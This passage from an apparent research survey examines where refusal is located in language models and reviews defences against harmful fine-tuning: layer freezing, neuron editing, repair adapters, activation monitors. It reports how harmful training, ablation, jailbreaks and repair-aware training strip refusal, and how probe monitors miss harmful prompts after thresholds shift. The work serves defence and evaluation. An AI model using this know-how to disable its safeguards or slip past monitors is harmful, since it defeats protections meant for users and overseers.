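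How much redundancy a model has also depends on its training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) adds redundancy deliberately by finding a direction whose removal stops refusal, training the model to refuse without it, and repeating the process with all the directions found so far removed. Models trained this way would be a good test of localisation methods, because the researcher knows beforehand that several directions can each produce refusal.

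### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation can also give a component a value that no prompt would produce. Ahmad and colleagues measure how far an intervention goes with

dose = 2 × (v − m) / (a − b)

Here, a is the component's activation on the prompt, b is its activation on a matched prompt of the opposite kind, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the value the researcher sets. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, and a dose of −1 sets it to b.

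Suppose a head's activation is 5 on a harmful request and 3 on a matching harmless one. Patching sets it to 3, a dose of −1. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × (0 − 4) / 2 = −4, four times as far from the midpoint as the harmless value. The dose from zeroing differs for every pair of prompts and is largest where the two activations are close together. A sweep that sets components to zero may therefore test some of them within their normal range and others far outside it.

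Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation for a related reason. When they zero-ablated one head in a small model, the final rescaling enlarged the remaining signals on every token they examined. It did so on 91% of those tokens when they instead replaced the head's output with its output from other text.

### Effects that don't add up

Most studies score components one at a time and then treat the highest-scoring ones as a group. In the toy model, ablating layer 14 or layer 15 alone does not change the score, but ablating both lowers it by 3. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of patching a group includes interactions among its members that no single-component score can measure.

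*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared the effects of ablating heads separately and together in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The model favoured the correct name by a margin of 2.57. Ablating 11 heads separately lowered the margin by amounts that sum to 0.67, but ablating them together lowered it by 1.30. For 11 random heads, the sum and the joint effect were about the same, so the difference seems to be a sign of redundancy. One could test for redundancy among the layers of a refusing model in the same way. The transplants of MLP blocks already suggest that the effects of layers on refusal aren't additive, though the counts there were noisy.

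### The precedent from factual knowledge

Researchers studying how models store facts ran into the same problem earlier. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best layer for changing a fact is the one where the fact seems to be stored. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

Researchers can locate a fact in a model with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model answers "Seattle" with probability 0.92. Adding noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability comes back. A large recovery means those layers carry the fact.

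Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, changing one MLP layer at a time. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero in most layers. It should be positive if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

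ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. They therefore repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to recover the right answer from the noisy prompt.

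Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, but an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. They conclude that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, so a successful edit may not confirm where a fact is stored. The choice of layer still mattered a great deal to how well editing worked.

Later work has partly explained the gap, notably Billa's finding that the logit lens predicts where steering works much better than a probe does.

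Some of this also applies to refusal. In Mistral 7B, for example, editing layer 13 worked almost as well as editing a "critical" layer. But while a model stores thousands of facts, possibly in different layers, many harmful requests seem to share much of one refusal mechanism. Average results for each layer may therefore be more useful for refusal than they were for facts. To find out, one could measure the effects of patching and editing at every layer for several hundred harmful requests and run the same regression. No published result settles whether patching would add anything.

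### Which explanation fits which conflict

For each of the main conflicts between methods, the table gives the explanation that fits best and an experiment that could show whether the conflict is simply a mistake.

| Conflict | Best explanation | Deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: deletion points to layers 2–6, neuron counts to 12–16 | A chain, perhaps with general damage from deletion | Swap the outputs of layers 2–6 between matched harmful and harmless requests instead of deleting the layers |
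| Llama 2: six heads can cause refusal, but the model refuses without them | Redundancy | Ablate the six heads, score all the others again and look for larger effects |
| Llama 2: a head in layer 2 matters under one kind of ablation only | Activations outside the normal range | Give the head its output from a matched harmless request |
| Llama 2: deleting layers above 13 does little, but shifting activations there works | Steering overrides the normal computation | Shift activations only as far as the harmless average, and compare with a random direction |
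| Llama 2: safety neurons are mostly in attention, but transplants favour the MLP | Trained MLPs depend on older attention components | Restore base weights in equal numbers of attention and MLP safety neurons |
| 8B Llama models: several methods point to layers 6–12, others to 22–28 | A chain with a late stage for wording | Intervene at each depth and score wording and harmful content separately |
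| Gemma 2 9B: patching peaks at layers 37–41, the refusal direction at 27–31 | Late patches copy a nearly finished answer | Patch each layer's own output instead of the whole stream |
| Qwen: transplants favour layers 8–11, other methods the upper half | Different models and small counts | Repeat the transplants several times with Qwen 2.5 7B and its base version |
| Layer scaling: the best upper limit changes with the prompts | Noise, or no fixed boundary | Compare random halves of one prompt set, then compare different sets |

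The first conflict matters most because it is the largest disagreement about a single model. Swapping the outputs of layers 2 to 6 avoids the main weakness of the deletion studies because it keeps activations close to their normal range. If the swap stops refusal, those layers carry information about harm that later layers need. If only deletion stops it, deletion is probably damaging the model in general.

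The explanations for the Qwen and layer-scaling conflicts are the least certain. A chain could explain the Qwen results, but so could chance. For layer scaling, if the peak moves as much between two halves of one prompt set as between different sets, the measurement is too noisy to locate a boundary.

### Perhaps there is no stable region

Researchers can use redundancy and self-repair to explain away almost any failed prediction. If ablating a supposed safety layer has no effect, they can always say that another layer took over. The alternative explanation, that refusal has no stable location, therefore needs its own test.

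Zongmin Li and colleagues propose three requirements for a safety region: changing the region should change the model's safety, the change should not affect the model's other abilities, and different sets of harmful prompts should identify the same region. They argue that earlier studies had tested the first two requirements to some extent but not the third. The methods that Li and colleagues examined did not meet the third requirement.

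Compensation by other neurons can't easily explain the low overlaps, because SNIP and Wanda score the weights of an intact model, where nothing has been removed. The overlaps fit better with the idea that different requests depend on different weights, or that the scores pick up features of the prompts unrelated to safety.

Another version of the toy model shows what refusal without a fixed region might look like. Instead of layers 14 and 15, the 20 layers from 6 to 25 each add 0.3 to r. The total is still 6, and ablating any one layer still changes nothing. But patching one layer into a harmless request now raises the score only from −2 to −1.7. Causing a refusal takes seven layers, which can be any seven of the 20. Two searches that each picked seven at random would typically share only two or three.

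The transplant results look more like this version than the one with two redundant layers, where transplanting either layer alone would restore refusal completely. In the Qwen pair, no single block restored many refusals, but the number rose steeply as more blocks were added. However, removing the safety neurons broke refusal while removing random ones did little, so a small set of neurons may be essential to refusal even if those neurons are spread over many layers.

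Comparing the effects of ablating different regions would be more informative than measuring only how much the regions overlap. A researcher could use prompts about drugs to find one set of weights and prompts about cybercrime to find another, then ablate each set and test the model on both topics. If either ablation stopped refusals on both topics, the two sets would belong to a shared mechanism, even if they had few weights in common. If each ablation affected only its own topic, the model would have separate mechanisms. If ablating equally influential weights chosen using ordinary text had the same effect, there would be little reason to call either set a safety region.

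## Defences that freeze, edit or monitor chosen layers

Some defences depend more than others on safety behaviour being localised, so a layer can suit one defence and not another. Freezing a band of layers during further training works only if the frozen weights are enough to preserve refusal however the other weights change. Editing a layer to make the model safer works if changing that layer is an effective way to change the model's answers, even if refusal wasn't located there before. Monitoring a layer only requires that harm can still be detected there.

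Many of these defences are meant for fine-tuning services, which let customers train an aligned model on their own data. Harmful examples in that data, whether included by accident or on purpose, can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and even ordinary data can weaken it.

### Freezing the published safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li and colleagues propose a defence called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the safety layers they identified while the rest of the model trains. They report that SPPFT preserves safety much better than full fine-tuning, maintains performance and takes less computation. They also compare it with freezing other layers, which controls for the position of the frozen layers.

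Lee and colleagues point out that the models in that study were trained on either ordinary instructions or data containing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They tested the published bands on more damaging data, 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and froze an equally wide band higher up as a control. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that each model refused, as a range over three training runs.

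| Model | Published band | Before training | Nothing frozen | Band frozen | Higher band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3 mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published band preserved few refusals in any model. It worked best in Gemma, but the control did better in one of the three runs there. The published bands offer little protection against a customer who supplies harmful answers. The original result may still hold for ordinary data, which undermine refusal much less directly.

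### Freezing everything up to the damage

Lee and colleagues also chose their own layers to freeze. They ran the original model alongside a copy damaged by harmful training, and replaced the copy's residual stream at one layer with the original's at every step of the answer. In all six models they tested, refusal returned abruptly once the patched layer was high enough, around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then repeated the harmful training with every layer up to roughly that depth frozen (layers 0 to 17 in Llama).

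After training on 100 harmful examples, all six models still refused at most 3% of requests. When Lee and colleagues patched the new Llama copy, refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28. The training had removed refusal by changing layers above the frozen ones.

Those upper layers had also changed in the first copy, but the model still refused when they received undamaged activations from below. The patching had correctly located the damage from one training run, but it couldn't predict what training would do when the damaged layers were frozen. Even without freezing, the depth of the damage depends on the training. In Llama, it moved from a relative depth of 0.38 after five harmful examples to 0.53 after 100.

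Freezing the chosen layers did make the answers less harmful. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. In OLMo 2 13B, 89–95% of answers were unsafe with nothing frozen, 23–63% with the chosen layers frozen and 89–96% with the same number of top layers frozen. The lower layers had evidently preserved some of the model's safety behaviour, even though it no longer used its stock refusals.

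### Freezing works against light contamination

When the training set contained fewer harmful examples, freezing layers preserved refusal itself. The table lists the smaller training sets on which Lee and colleagues could compare freezing with their control.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Chosen layers frozen | Same number frozen at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
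| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama, the position of the frozen layers made a large difference. The lowest 18 layers and the highest 18 share layers 14 to 17, so the difference must come from freezing layers 0 to 13 instead of layers 18 to 31. This supports a greater role for the lower half under light training, but the regions compared are too broad to single out a band such as layers 6 to 12.

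The small difference in Yi is weak evidence about whether layer position matters. Lee and colleagues froze 40 of its 48 layers each time, so the two frozen sets share 32 layers and each has only eight that the other lacks.

A fine-tuning service is more likely to receive mostly legitimate data with some harmful examples. When five of 100 examples were harmful, Llama with its lower layers frozen refused 74–92% of harmful requests and still learned the legitimate task. The control refused 2–6%. With 15 harmful examples, the protected model refused 8–14%, and with 35 it refused at most 4%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect customers whose data are slightly contaminated by accident, but not a service whose customer chooses how much harmful data to include.

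### Why the freezing results conflict

Wei and colleagues had already reported that freezing did little to preserve safety. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety in Llama 2 7B chat and trained the rest on examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received no recognised refusal.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
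|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

This experiment used harmless training examples, so it doesn't show that freezing fails against harmful fine-tuning, although it is sometimes cited as evidence of that. It also has no comparison with freezing random weights, so the improvement with ten examples may come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

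Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report more success with neurons. Their method, RSN-Tune, separates safety neurons from the foundation neurons that the model uses for general text, so that training on a new task disturbs safety less. But they found too few separate safety neurons to protect a model fully, so their result differs from that of Wei and colleagues only in degree.

The strength of the training explains much of the disagreement. In Wei and colleagues' study, freezing helped somewhat with ten examples and hardly at all with 100. Lee and colleagues' freeze protected Llama 3.1 8B against ten harmful examples but had failed by 25. The two studies used different data and froze different parts of the model, but in both, protection weakened with more training examples.

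The type of training data explains only part of the conflict. Training on harmful answers directly teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, which probably accounts for much of the gap between the original SPPFT results and Lee and colleagues' retest. But Wei and colleagues used ordinary instructions, as Shen Li and colleagues did in part of their study, and still found little protection.

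The remaining possible explanation is that one method froze whole layers and the other froze individual weights. The published band in Llama 2 is nine of 32 layers, which hold 28% of the weights in all 32. In one test, Wei and colleagues froze almost exactly the same share of weights, but these were scattered through every layer, so training could still change all the layers. Whole frozen layers may resist light training better for this reason, but they don't resist strong training, since Lee and colleagues' frozen layers also failed.

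The studies may disagree partly because they score safety differently. Lee and colleagues found that freezing layers can make answers less harmful without bringing back refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues' search for refusal phrases would not have detected that improvement.

A direct test would compare freezing whole layers of Llama 2 with freezing the same number of scattered weights, with a random control for each. Researchers would train every version on ordinary, mixed and harmful data, with 5 to 100 examples of each. They would also need to match the learning rate and number of passes, because the number of examples alone doesn't determine how far the weights move.

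### Editing a few layers or neurons

An edit can work even if the edited layer doesn't resist later changes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' SN-Tune, which trains only the safety neurons, lowered the harmful score from 65.5 to 2.0 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 70.8 to 4.5 in Mistral 7B v0.2 and from 93.5 to 3.0 in Vicuna 13B. They also used it to create refusal in base models that had little before, which shows that a successful edit doesn't have to strengthen an existing mechanism.

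Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, repair a model after a customer's data has damaged it. They first scale each layer of the original model up and down, one at a time, and count refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts. The score is

sensitivity = (refusals when scaled up − refusals when scaled down) / size of the scaling

They calculate this for changes of 10% and 20% and keep the larger value. The score is positive if strengthening the layer increases refusal and negative if it reduces refusal. They then train a small LoRA adapter on the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful prompts with safe answers.

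After training on data that was 10% harmful on average, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 11.54% of test prompts. The repair reduced this to 0.08% and left accuracy on the customer's task, classifying film reviews, almost unchanged at 92.3%. When all the training examples were harmful, it cut unsafe answers from 36.7% to 0.2%. Unlike a freeze, the repair is applied after the customer's training, so the customer can't train around it unless they can train the model again.

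The repaired models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. When the harmful requests were in Zulu, 61.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 66.8% without the repair. On a collection of handwritten jailbreaks, 15.5% were unsafe with the repair and 18.2% without it.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired other layers instead, which tests whether the chosen two were special. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

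| Repaired layers | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 49.4 |
| Lowest-scoring layer | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring layer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Other layers | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their view that both chosen layers are essential. In Mistral, repairing other layers removed more than 99% of the unsafe answers. In Qwen, repairing other layers worked somewhat less well than repairing the chosen pair, but the difference is only nine unsafe answers against two if each figure comes from 1,000 answers. If "other layers" means all the remaining ones, the adapter for those layers was also much larger than the one for the chosen pair, so the comparison doesn't control for adapter size.

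The layer-specific editing of 2024 gave a similar result in Mistral, where editing a supposedly ordinary layer nearly matched editing a critical one. *UpSafe°C* adds new safety capacity only to layers where harmful and harmless inputs separate clearly, and lets the operator adjust the balance between safety and usefulness while the model runs. But the steering experiments showed that a layer with clear separation can still be a poor place to intervene.

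An edit can also restore refusal without restoring the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back into damaged models across various bands of layers. The best edited version of Llama refused only 37% of harmful requests, compared with 92% before the damage. One edited version of Qwen 2.5 14B refused 98%, almost the same as the original, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original model had refused.

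### Defences choose different layers

Zhang and colleagues compared their layer scores with those of three other defences on Llama 3.1 8B. Panacea measures how much its own optimisation changes each layer's weights. Targeted Vaccine measures how strongly harmful training data affect each layer's activations. *Surgery* (2026) examines attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention from many heads.

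| Defence | Five highest-ranked layers | Shared with SLDR's top five | Shared with SLDR's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLDR | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 | – | – |
| Panacea | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Targeted Vaccine | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 | 0 | 4 |
| *Surgery* | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 2 |

The third column compares the five highest-ranked layers, and the fourth compares the top ten. Two random lists of ten layers out of 32 would share 10 × 10 / 32, or about three, on average, so none of the overlaps in the fourth column is notable. Two random lists of five would share at least two layers about one time in six.

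*Surgery* nevertheless calls the results of earlier defences largely consistent, because they emphasise early and middle layers. Those layers make up most of a model, so such broad agreement is little help in deciding which ones to freeze.

SLDR's ranking also weakens the case for a contiguous safety band, because strengthening layers 10, 13 and 15 increased refusals while strengthening layers 8 and 12 reduced them. Yet steering studies have taken the refusal direction from layer 12 of the same model. A layer can contain a clear refusal signal even if scaling up all its weights makes refusal less likely.

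All four defences can still work even if there is little agreement about where refusal is in the model. They train or constrain the model in different ways, so a layer that suits one procedure may not suit another.

### Monitoring harm after refusal has failed

Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on the harmfulness representation surviving when refusal fails.

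More recent evidence partly supports this. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) trained harmfulness probes, which classified requests as harmful or harmless, and refusal probes, which read the model's decision to refuse or comply, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness probes still scored 0.98 in both models, but the refusal probes failed. A monitor should therefore detect whether a request is harmful, because a model damaged by fine-tuning may no longer represent a decision to refuse.

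Lee and colleagues trained probes on six models before harmful training and applied the same probes afterwards. AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across four depths and three runs per model. Probes trained separately on three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, close to the 0.946 to 0.976 of their aligned versions. Most of the signal the probes detect apparently comes from pretraining, which may be why training that removes refusal leaves it largely intact.

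However, a monitor with a high AUROC can still fail. Suppose harmful prompts score 4 on average, harmless ones score −4, and the monitor flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 6, the averages become −2 and −10. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC is unchanged, but the monitor now flags almost no harmful prompts.

Something similar happened in the damaged models. With the original threshold, the probes classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and colleagues then reset the threshold so that 95% of a sample of harmless prompts fell below it. The table gives accuracy on 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, where labelling every prompt harmless would score 33%.

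| Model | Depth 0.3 | Depth 0.45 | Depth 0.6 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 84–94% | 81–92% | 45–73% | 76–83% |

The two lower depths did better in all three models. *Geometry-Lite* showed that the choice of layer makes little difference to a probe in an undamaged model. The choice may matter more after harmful training, when the lower layers seem to preserve the original reading better.

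These results are optimistic because the probes were trained on the same prompts. In a stricter test on Llama, with separate prompts for training, calibration and testing, resetting the threshold raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts from 60% to 71%. Since 91–96% of harmless prompts passed, an average of 71% means the monitor caught only about half of the harmful ones. The monitor probably relied partly on vocabulary, because a classifier that used only the words in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 for the probes.

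SLDR monitors prompts to decide when to switch on its repair adapter. It compares a prompt's activation at the highest-scoring layer with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and uses the adapter only if the harmful ones are closer on average. In one test, the model sorted news stories with 84.3% accuracy under this scheme, compared with 72.7% when the adapter was always on. But if the monitor misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the request goes to the unrepaired model.

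*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF) monitors training data to find examples that would weaken safety, even if they look harmless. The provider can remove these before training, while the model used to screen them is still intact, which avoids the shifted threshold. But LARF's task is harder than Latent Guard's because it has to predict what an example will do to the model, and a recipe or maths solution may do damage without containing any sign of harm.

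### Spreading refusal over more of the model

If training can work around protected neurons, a developer might instead try to make refusal depend less on them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) does this with a method called ABS-Align. It identifies safety neurons from differences in average activation, freezes them, and gradually removes them during further training, starting with the most important. The model then has to develop refusal elsewhere.

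The finished model has both the original safety neurons and the new ones. The study reports that one round is enough to stop attacks that disable a small set of neurons. ABS-Align still needs a method that finds neurons refusal depends on, but the method doesn't have to find all of them. This result doesn't show whether the added redundancy also protects refusal against extensive harmful training, which can change many neurons at once.

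### What success says about location

Wang and Veitch's objection to successful edits applies to defences as well. A ratio expresses how serious it is in a given case:

strength of evidence = chance of success if the chosen layers are special / chance of success if they are not

If training the right layers works 99% of the time and training arbitrary layers works 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.04, so success is almost no evidence that the chosen layers are special. If arbitrary layers work only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 10, and success is much stronger evidence. For many edits, a high success rate with arbitrary layers is realistic, because training is good at finding some way to produce the desired answer and any layer can add to the residual stream.

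Researchers can estimate the second probability only by trying other layers. The table lists the defences for which such a comparison is relevant to the choice of layers.

| Defence | Comparison | Advantage of the chosen location |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the published bands | Lee and colleagues froze equally wide bands higher up | None clear with 100 harmful examples |
| Freezing all layers up to the damage | Lee and colleagues froze as many layers at the top | Large in Llama and OLMo 2 7B with few harmful examples |
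| Freezing safety weights | No random weights | Unknown |
| Layer-specific editing, 2024 | Single edits to layers 13 and 26 of Mistral | Small over layer 13, large over layer 26 |
| Editing the "toxic layer" | Single edits to layers 1, 15 and 31 of Mistral | Large, but the chosen layer is the last one |
| SLDR | Zhang and colleagues repaired other layers | Small in Qwen, almost none in Mistral |

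A control also has to match the size of the weight change. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that keeps only the part of a harmful weight change that lies along directions from the original safety training. After ordinary harmful training in Llama, this repair restored refusal to 88–96%, while simply shrinking the change to the same size restored it to 48–78%. After training designed to evade repairs, both methods restored refusal to at least 92%, so choosing those directions added nothing beyond making the harmful change smaller.

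A failed freeze can be just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues froze the layers where the damage from unrestricted training occurred, but this didn't preserve refusal. The failure shows that protecting those layers wasn't enough, though they may still play an important part.

### Tests before relying on a layer-targeted defence

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for defences based on localisation: tell the attacker about the defence, report where it stops working, test it on harmless requests, compare it with a matched control, and give the defender a warning of failure. The following tests are based on these checks and on the disagreements between localisation methods.

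1. **Other layers.** Repeat the defence on several randomly chosen sets of layers, with the same number of trainable or frozen weights and the same training effort. The sets should overlap as little as possible, or a comparison like the one in Yi can't show an effect of position.

2. **Other prompts.** Choose the layers again using harmful prompts from a different source. If the chosen layers change, the defence should work with either choice, or its developers should explain why one source is better. The low overlap between safety regions makes this necessary even when a method gives stable results within one collection.

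3. **An informed attacker.** Test the defence against someone who knows which layers it protects or repairs. Lee and colleagues restored refusal in four models by removing the two strongest directions from the harmful weight change. In Llama, training designed with that repair in mind reduced its benefit to zero.

4. **A range of training strengths.** Vary the amount and share of harmful data, the length of training and the parts of the model that training can change. The same repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate in Llama after short training of the attention weights, but only 35% after longer training of attention and MLP weights. The second case involved no attempt to evade the repair.

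5. **Harmful and harmless requests.** Measure refusals, harmful content and ordinary performance separately, and include jailbreaks and languages other than English. A defence that preserves warnings but not stock refusals may still be useful, while one that refuses two thirds of harmless prompts is not.

6. **A warning when it fails.** Check whether the operator can detect a failed defence before users do. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the pattern of weight changes in 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama. With a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs. For a monitor that reads activations, this test should include new prompts and a fresh check of the threshold after every fine-tune.
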